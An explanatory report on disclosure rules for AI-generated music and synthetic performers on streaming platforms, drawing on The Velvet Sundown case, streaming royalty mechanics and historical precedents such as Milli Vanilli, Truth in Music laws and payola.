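# Disclosure Rules for Synthetic Performers on Streaming and Recommendation Platforms

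## Synthetic performers, and how streaming services pay and recommend

A synthetic performer is a singer, band or other act whose voice, image or identity comes from generative AI and belongs to no identifiable real person. Audiences can easily mistake such an act for a human one. Since 2025, music streaming services and the record industry have been writing rules for disclosing that these acts are synthetic, and the rules changed almost monthly during 2026. The issue drew wide attention after The Velvet Sundown, a psychedelic rock band, appeared in June 2025 on Spotify, the largest streaming service.

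### The Velvet Sundown

The band's Spotify page that month showed two albums, *Floating On Echoes* (June 5) and *Dust and Silence* (June 20), and a "Verified Artist" mark, which at the time meant only that somebody had claimed the profile. Mouriquand (2025), in *The Velvet Sundown explained*, gives the line-up from the band's biography: Gabe Farrow on vocals and mellotron, Lennie West on guitar, Milo Rains on bass and synthesizer, and Orion "Rio" Del Mar on percussion. None of the four appeared anywhere else online. The Playground's *How The Velvet Sundown Expose the Growing Uncertainty of AI Authorship* points out that the credits on every song listed only the band's own name as writer, performer and source.

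Many listeners probably never opened the page. The songs reached them through playlists, where they saw a band name and a song title. Some of these playlists were Discover Weekly, which Spotify's software generates for each user every week, and others were run by users, some with hundreds of thousands of followers. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay*, a 2025 NPR story, describes both routes.

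Reddit users who kept finding the songs in Discover Weekly searched for the band and found nothing. In *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?*, the music writer Dalla Riva recalls a Reddit post that put the band's audience at 300,000 monthly listeners (accounts that have played an artist at least once in the past 28 days). Dalla Riva then looked into the band and concluded that AI had almost certainly produced the songs, the biography and the pictures. Deezer, a smaller French service with its own software for detecting AI audio, put a notice on *Dust and Silence* saying that some tracks might be AI-made.

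According to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025), a man calling himself Andrew Frelon told Rolling Stone on July 2 that he was the band's spokesman and that the project was an "art hoax" made with Suno, a service that turns written descriptions into songs. The band disowned him. On July 3 Frelon admitted that he had nothing to do with the band. He had been running a fake X account in its name, and reporters had written to it by mistake. On July 5 the band's own accounts acknowledged that The Velvet Sundown was a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", and its new Spotify biography carried the same text.

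Frelon's prank led to errors in published accounts. The indignant denials that many articles quote probably came from his account, not the band's. Press reports of the detail about Suno are based on his claims. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University policy paper, credits the disclosure to the band's "self-claimed creator", apparently meaning Frelon.

The band's audience figures also need careful reading, because the audience more than quadrupled while journalists were writing about the band. It had passed a million monthly listeners by the week of the admission, according to the wire report in The Star's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band Velvet Sundown admits* (2025), and Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* later put it above 1.4 million. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told NPR that such acts get a burst of plays from press attention and lose it once the novelty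 wears off. The Fader also raised the possibility of fake plays, though Dalla Riva doubted that the makers had bought them.

The Velvet Sundown broke no Spotify rule. Spotify accepted AI-generated music and did not ask anyone to disclose it. "Spotify doesn't police the tools artists use in their creative process," a spokesperson told NPR. The company prohibited impersonation, spam and deception, and said it would penalize or remove content that misled listeners. But it also let artists present their work under a real name, a band name or a pseudonym, and its impersonation rule covered only the impersonation of existing artists, so the band's four invented members did not violate it. The profile stayed up, and a third album followed on July 14.

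Nearly a year later, on June 28, 2026, the band released a cover of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You" on Spotify and on Tidal, a smaller service. It still had no AI label on either service, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. That August, Spotify announced its AI Persona badge for profiles whose public identity appears to be an AI-generated person.

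### The recording, the performer and the borrowed voice

Arguments about "AI music" tend to run four different things together.

An AI-generated track is a recording whose creative elements come wholly or mainly from generative AI, as when someone types a description into Suno and releases the result. An AI-assisted track is made mostly by people, with generative AI supplying some of the expressive parts, as when a singer records her own voice and guitar and has software generate the strings. Companies and trade bodies draw the line between the two in different places. Some uses of AI fit neither definition. On the Beatles' "Now and Then", which NPR cites as a benign case, AI cleaned up John Lennon's demo recording but added no new parts.

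"Synthetic performer" describes who is supposed to be singing, regardless of how the recording was made. Spotify made the same distinction when it announced its AI Persona badge, which it said is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". If a real person releases Suno tracks under her own name and face, the tracks are AI-generated but the performer is not synthetic. A photorealistic singer who does not exist is a synthetic performer even if human writers and session players recorded the album. The Velvet Sundown combined a synthetic performer with AI-generated music, so it is a vivid but slightly misleading example.

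An unauthorized clone imitates a real singer's voice without the singer's consent. In 2023 Spotify and other platforms took down a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd after their label's parent, Universal Music Group, invoked copyright. Because a clone harms an identifiable person who can take legal action, the obvious remedies are requiring permission and removing the track. Spotify's September 2025 policy allows AI clones only if the imitated artist consents (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*). A synthetic performer such as Gabe Farrow imitates no particular singer who could complain. If he wrongs anyone, it is the listeners who believed he was real or the musicians who competed with him, and a disclosure label is a more natural remedy for that than a takedown. The disclosure rules examined here therefore concern AI-generated tracks, AI-assisted tracks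 and synthetic performers.

### How a track reaches a listener

Suppose a creator makes a song with Suno and wants it on every major service. The song is handed over four times before it reaches listeners, and the information that AI made it can be lost each time.

When a song is generated, its creator and the generator's operator both know how it was made. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in the NPR story why the generator should not add a watermark, a hidden signal in the audio that software can read later. Without one, the song is an ordinary audio file.

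The creator then needs a record label or distributor, because services take their music from these companies, as a member of the Apple Music team explained in an interview on Dailymotion. A distributor delivers a musician's recordings, with their titles and credits, to the services. The Velvet Sundown used DistroKid, a popular distributor. Creators can disclose their use of AI on the distributor's upload form only if it has a question about AI, which they can also answer falsely or leave blank. People are unlikely to check each song by hand because creators can upload so many. Dalla Riva estimated in 2025 that generating tens of thousands of songs and distributing them to every platform would cost less than $500 a year.

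Next the distributor sends the recording, usually to many services at once, with a file of metadata. The industry's shared format for this file, DDEX, includes credits for AI use. A declaration of AI use reaches a service only if the distributor's system writes it into the right field and the service's system reads that field. Apple's planned "Made With AI" label depends on this step, because content providers will have to identify tracks in which generative AI created a material part (Barmack, *Apple Music's Big AI Test*). The voluntary "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels that record-industry bodies and performers' groups announced on July 10, 2026 also depend on it. According to IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026), these voluntary labels cover the sound recording but not lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art, so an AI-generated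 band photograph would not trigger one.

A performer's public identity does not have to arrive with the track. Artists and their teams write the biography and upload the photographs through the service's own tools, such as Spotify for Artists. Even flawless track credits for *Dust and Silence* would have covered only how the songs were made, not whether Lennie West was a person. Spotify now takes declarations about identity through Spotify for Artists and has reviewers look at profiles. Services can also find some undeclared AI use with detectors, software that estimates from the audio whether AI generated a track. Deezer runs one, Apple has built its own, and Tidal uses an outside partner's.

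Finally, a service may have the information but show it where few people look, and someone playing a long mix in the kitchen isn't looking at the screen at all. The Velvet Sundown's album allows a clean comparison because, in the same weeks, it carried a notice on Deezer and none on Spotify.

Some evidence suggests that listeners underestimate how much AI-generated music is in their collections. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that 74% of streaming users believed their playlists held no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% had at least one such track. The survey and the library check covered different people, and a single track was enough to count, even in a library of thousands. Deezer also benefits from a high figure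 because it licenses its detector to other companies. Even so, these caveats seem unlikely to bring the 57% down to near the quarter or so of surveyed users who did not rule out having such music.

### What a recommender does

Services suggest most of this music through a recommender, which is software that chooses songs for each listener. The recommender uses data on which songs people finish, skip, save or add to playlists, and it compares listeners with one another. If people who often play one song also keep playing a second, it suggests the second to others who like the first. Whether the performer exists doesn't affect its suggestions unless the service adds a rule about it.

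Dalla Riva describes how The Velvet Sundown got its audience. Someone searches Spotify for "Vietnam War" and finds a popular playlist called "Vietnam War Music", where Velvet Sundown songs are scattered among many by Creedence Clearwater Revival and the Rolling Stones. The listener shuffles the playlist, hears an unfamiliar song in a familiar style, assumes it is by a minor band of the period and lets it play. Enough of these plays count as engagement, and the recommender begins to offer the band to people who never saw the playlist. Dalla Riva found that a few accounts seemed to be behind these playlists and suspected that the band's makers ran them, which is reasonable but unproved.

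### How streams become money

Each play also moves money. Under the usual arrangement, the pro-rata pool, a service sets aside a part of its revenue for recordings and divides it by share of streams:

payment = pool × (track's streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose a month's royalty pool is $1,000 and listeners play 100,000 streams. A track with 1,000 streams earns $10. Synthetic performers then add 25,000 streams, while subscription income, and therefore the pool, stays the same. The track's 1,000 streams now earn 1,000 × $1,000 ÷ 125,000 = $8, and the synthetic performers' tracks earn $200. The track's $2 loss is royalty dilution. It occurs whether people or bots play the added streams, unless the service detects and excludes the bot streams.

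Artists can also lose income if the recommender plays synthetic performers in their place. Total streams stay at 100,000, but the track may get 750 plays instead of 1,000, and it earns $7.50. Real contracts are more complicated than this formula. The service pays the label or distributor, which passes on a share, and some services, including Deezer, have changed how they weight streams.

### How much arrives, and how much anyone hears

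The payment formula does not count uploads, so a track that nobody plays earns nothing from the pool. Nearly all of the most widely quoted numbers about AI music count uploads, so they don't measure how much of the pool goes to AI music.

The best-known figure for the AI-generated share of uploads comes from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), dated April 20. The 2025 date that some reports attach to the 44% belongs to a separate fraud figure in the same announcement. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* gives the earlier figure, from January. AppleInsider reported that Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, gave a comparable share in an interview two days after Deezer's announcement. Tidal published its own numbers on November 24, when it announced a ban on wholly AI-generated tracks.

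| Service | Period | Share of new tracks found to be fully AI-generated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | January 2025 | about 10% (10,000 a day) | Deezer |
| Deezer | January 2026 | 39% (60,000 a day) | Music Business Worldwide |
| Deezer | April 2026 | 44% (nearly 75,000 a day) | Deezer |
| Deezer | June 2026, at peak | over 50% | Deezer |
| Apple Music | April 2026 | more than a third | AppleInsider |
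| Tidal | 90 days to late November 2026 | 43% | Giella |
| Tidal | November 6, 2026 | over 60% | Giella |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each company uses its own detector or its partner's, and a peak-day figure is higher than a 90-day average. In October 2026 Deezer was still receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives the share above 50% for peak days only. Still, three services with different audiences reported figures of the same order of magnitude, as one would expect if distributors send the same tracks to all of them.

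AI-generated tracks make up nearly half of new music deliveries but a small share of listening. Fully AI-generated tracks draw between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer and under 0.5% of listening on Apple Music. Tidal's music lead, Robert Andersen, said that 96% of AI-generated songs get no plays.

The upload figures also count recordings, not performers, and no service has published a comparable share for synthetic performers. The closest figure is from Spotify, which said in October 2026 that it had put the AI Persona badge on thousands of artist profiles, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Spotify began with artists above a certain audience size, so the count leaves out acts with few or no listeners, which are presumably most synthetic performers.

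## What earlier authenticity scandals changed

Long before generative AI, producers and promoters misled audiences about who was performing. Some of the resulting scandals led to lawsuits and others to disclosure laws, several of which are still in force. The laws cover concerts, touring groups and radio airplay, and each relies on someone in the business to disclose what audiences can't detect by listening.

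### Milli Vanilli

Milli Vanilli was a pop duo, Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, who lip-synced to songs that other people had sung. Their German producer, Frank Farian, hired the real singers. EURweb's *Milli Vanilli Class Action Lawsuit Over Lip Sync Scandal Settled* names Charles Shaw and John Davis as the lead vocalists. "Girl You Know It's True" and "Blame It on the Rain" were huge hits, and the duo won the Grammy for best new artist.

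In November 1990 Farian announced that the two men had only looked good and lip-synced. The Carolina Times (1990) reported that he felt forced to go public because they wanted to sing on the next album and he had refused. So the secret came out because the people keeping it quarreled. The Grammys' organizers took back the award.

Suspicion soon spread to singers who had sung on their own records. A $1-million lawsuit over "false and deceptive packaging" led to allegations that Paula Abdul was not the only lead vocalist on her 1988 album. Abdul replied, "That is my voice," in the Los Angeles Times' *Paula Abdul* (1991).

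Buyers of Milli Vanilli's records also sued. The New York Times' *Judge Rejects Milli Vanilli Refund Plan* (1991) counted at least 26 lawsuits claiming that the duo's label, Arista Records, had defrauded consumers. Many failed. A federal judge in Philadelphia refused to certify two of them as class actions, in which a few buyers sue on behalf of all. The plaintiffs in those two cases had alleged fraud, negligent misrepresentation, racketeering and breaches of state consumer law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli Lawsuits Denied* (1991).

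In a Chicago case, Arista and its parent, Bertelsmann Music Group, offered $3 to anyone who had bought the CD, $2 for a tape or vinyl album and $1 for a single. Arista estimated the cost at $25 million or more. Fans could collect only by buying another record, and Judge Thomas O'Brien rejected the offer on August 12, 1991, because of that condition.

About two weeks later O'Brien approved a settlement that paid the same sums without a new purchase, plus $2.50 for concertgoers who had a ticket stub or other proof. Up to 10 million Americans were eligible, according to Tech Insider's *Small Victory for Milli Vanilli Fans* (1991), which reprints a newspaper report from the time. Under the final order of March 24, 1992, record buyers had to produce a bar-code tag showing they had bought the item before November 27, 1990. Concertgoers got 5% of the ticket price, up to $2.50. Few people keep cassette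 packaging that long, so the actual payout was probably far below the theoretical one.

Arista and Bertelsmann also paid Yolo County, California, $100,000 to settle charges of false advertising and unfair competition, and agreed to pay up to $100,000 more into a state consumer-protection fund, the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1991) reported. General consumer law had some force against a fake performer, even without a special law on lip-syncing. But it worked only after the records had sold, and the reported terms included no labeling requirement for future releases.

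### The lip-sync bills

State legislators tried to make promoters warn fans about lip-syncing before selling concert tickets. Assemblymen Neil Cohen and Joseph Mecca introduced one such bill in New Jersey. Many real singers mimed to their own recordings, and Donny Osmond said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Lip-Syncing* (1990) that the practice was not new. According to Time, promoters replied that they meant no deceit and that recorded music cut costs and brought shows closer to what fans saw on MTV.

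Michigan's *Senate Bill No. 82* (1991) had the broadest trigger. If any portion of a concert used a recording in place of live singing or playing, even a single taped drum part, the tickets and advertisements would have had to carry a notice that portions were pre-recorded. A promoter who failed to notify the venue and ticket agents would have committed a felony, with a fine of up to $50,000. A large share of pop tours would have carried the same notice, so it would not have helped audiences tell a singer with a backing track from a duo who never sang.

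Washington's *House Bill 1844* (1991), introduced on the same day in February, proposed fines per ticket sold of up to $500 for the ticket agent, $5,000 for the promoter and $50,000 for the artist. For a show with 10,000 tickets, the promoter's maximum would have been $50 million. The bill covered only recorded vocals, and a promoter could escape liability by showing that the artist had promised in a contract not to use any, which was sensible because the artist would know. But an announcement that recorded vocals "would or might be used" also satisfied the bill, so a cautious promoter would have printed that they might be used on every ticket, even for shows with live vocals.

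Neither bill appears to have become law. New Hampshire did pass one, and it may be the only state that did. Its *Disclosure of Information Relating to Musical Performances* (1992) took effect on January 1, 1993, and the statute remains in the state's code. It works as a chain:

1. A promoter who knows, before tickets go on sale, that all the lead vocals will be recordings must notify the venue and every ticket agent in writing.
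2. The venue must print the act's name and "VOCALS PRE-RECORDED" on the face of each ticket, and put a similar notice in its advertisements.
3. Ticket agents must post a notice beside the sales window and read one out before completing a telephone sale.

Breaking any of these duties is a misdemeanor, and the state's attorney general enforces them. The law avoids Michigan's excess of notices, but the word "all" means that one verse sung live removes the duty. A promoter who doesn't ask the band may also avoid the duty by not "knowing". It is unclear how often anyone has printed the notice. In *Legislating Canned Performances*, a law-journal note on the wave of bills, Boessenecker (1992) concluded that such laws were unnecessary and would be ineffective.

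A more basic problem with New Hampshire's wording is that it required promoters to disclose that vocals were pre-recorded, but not whose voice was on the recording, which was what Milli Vanilli had deceived fans about. If the duo had played there in 1993 and the promoter had obeyed, the tickets would have read "Milli Vanilli vocals pre-recorded", and fans would have concluded that they were going to hear a recording of Pilatus and Morvan. The rule also applied only to venues that charged for entry, so records and music videos, from which most fans knew the duo, carried no notice.

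### Martha Wash and the credit for a voice

Many listeners knew Martha Wash's voice from "It's Raining Men," which she had sung as half of the Weather Girls. Around 1990, three dance acts, Seduction, Black Box and C+C Music Factory, released songs built on her vocals. She told Newman that she had recorded them for flat fees, as demos for other singers to learn from. The acts presented other women as the singers. Black Box used a French model, Katrin Quinol, who mimed in videos and in clubs. When Wash went to see Black Box perform in New York, some of the audience recognized her voice and walked away from the stage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martha Wash Gets Her Form Back* (1990).

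In 1990, Wash sued each act's record company: A&M over Seduction, RCA over Black Box, and Columbia, part of Sony, over C+C Music Factory. *Martha Wash*, a Rolling Stone profile (Newman, 2014), lists her claims against C+C's producers and label as "fraud, deceptive packaging and commercial appropriation". In November 1990, people who had bought Black Box's records also filed consumer-fraud suits, nine days after Pilatus and Morvan admitted they had not sung on Milli Vanilli's records.

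RCA said in its defense that it had believed Quinol was the singer. Its president, Joseph Galante, explained that RCA's British company had dealt with another company in Italy, which left New York "three times removed" from the facts. The producers knew who had sung, but the label that pressed and sold the album said it did not. The same problem matters for disclosure rules today, because a musician's declaration of AI use can be lost before it reaches the streaming service.

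All three suits ended in settlements. RCA paid a sum that court papers called "substantial" and signed Wash to an eight-album contract. The C+C suit took longer, and the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992) reported it still unresolved in June 1992. Sony eventually asked MTV to add a credit to the video for "Gonna Make You Sweat", naming Wash for vocals and Zelma Davis, the woman on screen, for "visualization". Stereogum's *Everybody Everybody (But One) Dance Now* dates that change to 1994, more than three years after the song topped the charts. The wording worked well because it separated the voice from the face, as disclosure of a synthetic performer also needs to do, without implying that Davis was a fraud. She could sing, and one of the producers said she had sung on 75% of the album.

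No federal statute seems to require vocal credits, though accounts of Wash's career often say her lawsuits made them compulsory by law. Newman's profile attributes the change to "federal legislation" covering all albums and music videos. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Study on the Moral Rights of Attribution and Integrity* (2017) reviewed American law on the right of creators, including performers, to be credited, and described a patchwork of federal and state laws and private contracts. Congress created an explicit right to claim authorship in 1990, the year Wash sued, but only for works of visual art. In 2003 the Supreme Court, in a case about an old television series, closed off some attempts to get credit through trademark law.

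The record industry's lobbying also suggests that Congress did not impose an attribution right on labels in the 1990s. In 2017 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the US labels' trade body, told the Copyright Office that "a new statutory attribution right" was unnecessary. It would hardly have called the right new if labels were already subject to it. The RIAA warned that crediting everyone involved would force streaming services into costly redesigns and be constrained by screen size, as TorrentFreak's *RIAA Says Artists Don’t Need “Moral Rights,” Artists Disagree* reported. The Copyright Office's final report, *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity*, offered Congress some possible amendments but concluded that the existing framework still gave important protection.

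One state rule comes close to the legend, but it predates Wash's suits. New Hampshire General Court (1973) required the packaging of a recording to name the manufacturer and the "actual performer, artist or group". An album marked "Black Box" would arguably have complied, since Black Box was the group. Wash's lawsuits may well have changed custom, and Stereogum credits them with helping to make it common to name guest singers. But she won her own gains through settlements.

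### Touring groups and the Truth in Music laws

For decades promoters have sent out groups called the Platters, the Drifters or the Marvelettes with nobody on stage who sang on the records. Audiences pay for the people behind a famous name, but most of the original singers' faces were never well known. Jon Bauman, a performer who helped write a model bill against the practice, called it "a sophisticated form of identity theft" in Pollstar's *Facing The Truth* (2006). He said some promoters put one old man in the line-up so that fans would assume the group was real. These groups also took work from genuine members.

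Bauman thought an act should have at least one musician from the original group. The Truth in Music laws that states passed are looser. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 88* distinguishes a "recording group", which has released a record under a name, from a "performing group", which wants to use that name. Soocher (2009) explains in *New Jersey Truth in Music Advertising Law Applies to Common Law Service Marks* that a performing group may use the name if it meets any one of several conditions. Typically it needs an original member with a right to the name, a registered trademark, the recording group's permission, or billing as a "tribute" or "salute".

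An original member on stage gives the audience some information about who is singing, but a trademark shows only who owns the name, so its owner can lawfully present strangers. In April 2009 a federal court ruled in a challenge involving the New Jersey law's constitutionality. According to Soocher, the law applies to common-law service marks, which are names that belong to a group through use without registration. A theater manager would find such ownership much harder to check than a line-up.

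State attorneys general enforce most of these laws, so a retired singer doesn't have to pay for a lawsuit. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Silence Musical Copycats* (2006) described civil penalties of $5,000 to $15,000, plus restitution, and reported that the bills met almost no opposition from either party. Illinois required "knock-off" groups to carry a disclaimer in their advertising. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 702* (2007) extended the duty to a group's promoter, manager or agent, which makes sense when the performers are hired by someone else.

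By 2009 more than 26 states had a Truth in Music law. When Hawaii passed one in 2020, Practice Source counted 34 others. The RIAA (2020) applauded Hawaii's legislators, though three years earlier it had opposed a general right to credit. These positions are consistent because a Truth in Music law protects the value of names on old records and places the burden on other people's concerts, while a right to credit would have placed it on labels and streaming services.

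Touring groups' compliance is hard to judge, partly because an undetected fake looks like a compliant show. One dispute over the Marvelettes ended in a settlement rather than state enforcement. A surviving member, Katherine Anderson Schaffner, and the estate of another, Gladys Horton, fought Larry Marshak, a long-time promoter of rival Marvelettes, with lawyers who worked for free. The settlement lets Marshak advertise "A Tribute to the Marvelettes" if all the words are in the same size of type. If he adds his own name, the words "Larry Marshak's Tribute" must be at least 75% as large as "Marvelettes". These terms come from the Vocal Group Hall of Fame's *Truth in Music*, where they were published by campaigners on one side of the dispute. Without a rule on type size, a promoter required to print "tribute" could print it very small.

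Truth in Music laws protect audiences only when an act takes the name of an earlier, real group, so they would not have applied to The Velvet Sundown, which took nobody's name.

### Payola and the duty to announce paid airplay

In the 1950s, record companies paid American disc jockeys to play their records, a practice called payola. The singers and records were real, but listeners didn't know that companies had paid for the airplay. Congress held hearings on payola soon after investigating rigged television quiz shows, and several disc jockeys admitted taking money, according to EBSCO's *Radio's Payola Scandal*.

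Section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934 already required stations to announce when somebody had paid for what they broadcast. According to the law-review history *Unmasking Hidden Commercials*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, had failed to apply this rule to practices that became common in the 1950s. The rule also had a gap, because the money went to the disc jockey and not to the station. On March 16, 1960, the FCC proposed to clarify that payments to employees who chose the programs counted too. Broadcasters "strongly opposed" this reading, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, and Congress settled the matter itself.

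The *Communications Act Amendments, 1960* (1960), signed that September, dealt with the two scandals in different ways. Congress banned the rigging of quiz contests outright, and it allowed paid airplay as long as stations announced it. The disclosure duty now works in steps:

1. Anyone who gives or takes payment for including something in a broadcast must report it before the broadcast, and the report must finally reach the station. The FCC applies this to the person who provides the money as well as the one who receives it.
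2. The station must use reasonable diligence to get that information from its employees and from the people it deals with.
3. The station announces the payment to listeners when the program airs.

Failing to report can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both under *47 U.S.C. § 508*. The FCC may waive the announcement where the public interest doesn't require it, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). The important difference from New Hampshire's concert law is that a station has a duty to ask and cannot simply remain ignorant.

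Stations and labels have still broken the rule repeatedly. In 2005 Warner Music Group paid $5 million to settle a "pay-for-play" investigation by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, who had already settled with another record company, according to Radio World's *Avoid the Payola Police*. Around 2020 an FCC commissioner, Michael O'Rielly, wrote to the major labels about payola after Rolling Stone suggested it was still common. Broadcast Law Blog reports that the RIAA had earlier told him it did not have the information he wanted. The FCC has also pursued unlabeled sponsorship outside music, and once proposed a fine of $13,376,200 against the television company Sinclair over news segments about a cancer institute.

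These cases suggest that it is hard to enforce disclosure of something listeners can't hear. Listeners can't tell by ear that a song was paid for, just as most can't tell that software sang it, and it took investigators with legal powers to find the payments. The cases don't prove that the 1960 law failed, since nobody can count the payments it deterred.

Payola rules deal with the recommender and the concert and touring laws with the performer. A listener who came across The Velvet Sundown in Discover Weekly might reasonably have wanted to know whether the band was real and whether anyone stood to gain from recommending it. Section 317 covers only broadcasters, so it doesn't apply to streaming services, even when rights holders accept lower royalties in exchange for extra promotion, as in Spotify's Discovery Mode.

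### Joyce Hatto and the database match

William Barrington-Coupe released about 100 CDs under the name of his wife, the British pianist Joyce Hatto, but many of the recordings were by other pianists. Her career seemed to flourish in old age, and admirers called her the greatest living pianist that almost no one had heard of.

Critics did not notice that recordings released under Hatto's name were by other pianists. On WNYC Studios' *Performance Artist*, the journalist Mark Singer described a distinguished critic who praised Hatto in a Rachmaninov concerto after reviewing the same performance under the real pianist's name. The British magazine Gramophone put the burden of proof on doubters, who had only their ears to go by, when it challenged them to produce evidence. Nobody did, and a writer for MusicWeb International remembered that the speculation more or less stopped.

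In February 2007 the Gramophone critic Jed Distler put Hatto's recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Studies* into a computer, and iTunes identified it as a disc by László Simon on the BIS label. Distler compared it with his own copy of Simon's disc, and the two sounded exactly the same, according to Stereophile's *Was Joyce Hatto the Greatest Pianist Almost Nobody Ever Heard Of?*. iTunes had compared only the track lengths with a database of known albums, as Techdirt's *iTunes Exposes Classical Music Hoax* (2007) explains, so the match could have been wrong. Gramophone therefore sent both discs to an audio engineer, Andrew Rose, who confirmed from the audio that Hatto's disc was a copy. A second Hatto disc also matched another pianist's.

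iTunes missed a third. *Purely Coincidental?* (2007), a set of slides by researchers who study recordings, notes that Rose had to identify Hatto's disc of Leopold Godowsky's studies on Chopin by analyzing the audio. Most of it was Carlo Grante's playing, and one track reportedly came from Marc-André Hamelin. That mixture may explain the miss, because a disc assembled from two albums has a series of track lengths that belongs to neither. The manual search was feasible only because so few pianists had ever recorded the whole set.

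Gramophone published the findings on February 15 in *Masterpieces Or Fakes?* (2007). Barrington-Coupe first said he could not explain the similarity, then denied any wrongdoing and claimed that Hatto had prepared her own copies of the Godowsky scores. *'I did it for my wife'* (Smith, 2007) reported that he confessed within two weeks in a letter to the head of BIS. No disclosure law followed, but anyone with a computer could now test a claim that critics had taken on trust.

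The Hatto inquiry identified stolen piano recordings by matching them with identical originals. The same test would find a stolen recording on a streaming service today, but it can't identify a newly generated song by a synthetic performer, because that song doesn't copy a particular recording. Services then have to rely on detectors, which only estimate how likely it is that a song is synthetic.

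### Lessons for a disclosure rule

| Case | What followed | Was it obeyed? | Design lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli Vanilli, 1990 | Refunds of $1 to $3 on records; New Hampshire's concert notice | Arista agreed to refunds; use of the concert notice is unclear | Word the notice around the fact that misled people, here whose voice it was |
| Martha Wash, 1990 | Private settlements and a corrected video credit | Yes, for the C+C video, but years late | Record who sang before the track passes between companies, and credit voice and face separately |
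| Touring groups, mid-2000s on | Truth in Music laws in about 35 states | Hard to measure; disputes continued | Name a public enforcer, and set the size of the label as well as its words |
| Payola, 1959–60 | Duty to report and announce paid airplay | In part; violations kept surfacing | Make everyone who knows report it, and make the publisher ask |
| Joyce Hatto, 2007 | Exposure and a confession, with no new law | No rule to obey | Check claims against independent data, and confirm a match before accusing anyone |

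## Decide which harm to listeners the rule addresses

When Spotify announced its AI Persona badge, it said listeners dislike discovering that an artist profile that "seems human" belongs to an AI-generated persona. Deezer addressed a different complaint in October 2026, when it promised a switch for people who want to avoid AI-generated music completely. A label that resolves one complaint can leave another unresolved, so drafters must choose which to address or write a separate provision for each.

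### Four complaints

Some listeners believe a person is singing when no such person exists. The performer's name, photograph and biography mislead them, whatever the recording sounds like.

Other listeners object to AI music on principle and want to avoid it. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) collected comments from 178 people after a listening experiment. One wrote that AI music "undermines and abuses artists", and another objected that companies had built it on musicians' work without consent. Some of these listeners also object to musicians losing income. Their complaint is the same whether the singer is invented or a star they have followed for years. In Deezer's 2026 survey of Germans, reported in *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), 57% would not accept a favorite act using a voice other than its own, and 54% would not accept a whole song made with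 little human involvement, but 43% had no objection to AI in production work such as mixing.

Fans can also become attached to a performer who does not exist, by following the singer's posts and believing the songs describe a real life. Fans of real singers form one-sided attachments too, but to someone who did live that life. Several people told Stammer and colleagues that an artist's personality or the history behind a song affected their judgment. This suggests some fans would feel cheated, but it doesn't show how many have bonded with an invented singer or how they reacted when they found out. There is less evidence for this harm than for the other three. One possible case is Olivia B. Moore, an AI artist who has active social media accounts and around 500,000 monthly listeners, according to the AI-music blog AI Musicpreneur.

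The last complaint is that mass-produced tracks can clutter search results and artist pages until people struggle to find what they came for. By October 2026 Deezer had tagged more than 14 million albums as containing AI-generated music, according to Wendel, who handles Deezer's press. Upload counts don't show how many searches these albums make harder. Manuel Moussallam of Deezer told The Verge in 2025 that he did not think the volume drastically changed the experience for users, but the volume has grown considerably since.

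### Whether listeners can tell

If people could recognize AI music by ear, they could avoid it without any rule. The evidence suggests that they mostly can't, although the best-known figure makes them seem worse at it than they are.

The 97% figure comes from a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025 from Ipsos, a polling company. Between October 6 and 10, Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, using quotas to keep each national sample proportional. Participants first listened to three tracks and said which were fully AI-generated, and Wendel reported that 97% failed. All three tracks were rock. AI software had produced two, and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference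 between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that the 97% figure counts anyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks as failing. Someone guessing at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants did. Because they did worse than chance, these particular tracks seem to have misled people, which is different from people hearing no difference. A "don't know" option, if the form had one, would account for part of the gap. When O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, one got all three right, and 43% of the individual judgments were correct. Several said that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and called it real.

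Three tracks from one genre are too few for a general conclusion. Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They took AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit, so the researchers did not choose the prompts, and paired them with songs by independent musicians from a 2019 collection, which predates Suno. They made some pairs at random and used software to choose others in which the two songs sounded very much alike. Each participant heard two pairs of each kind, without titles, and then a fifth pair containing the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as an attention check. Of the 653 people who logged on, 308 passed the check and had never heard any of the other songs.

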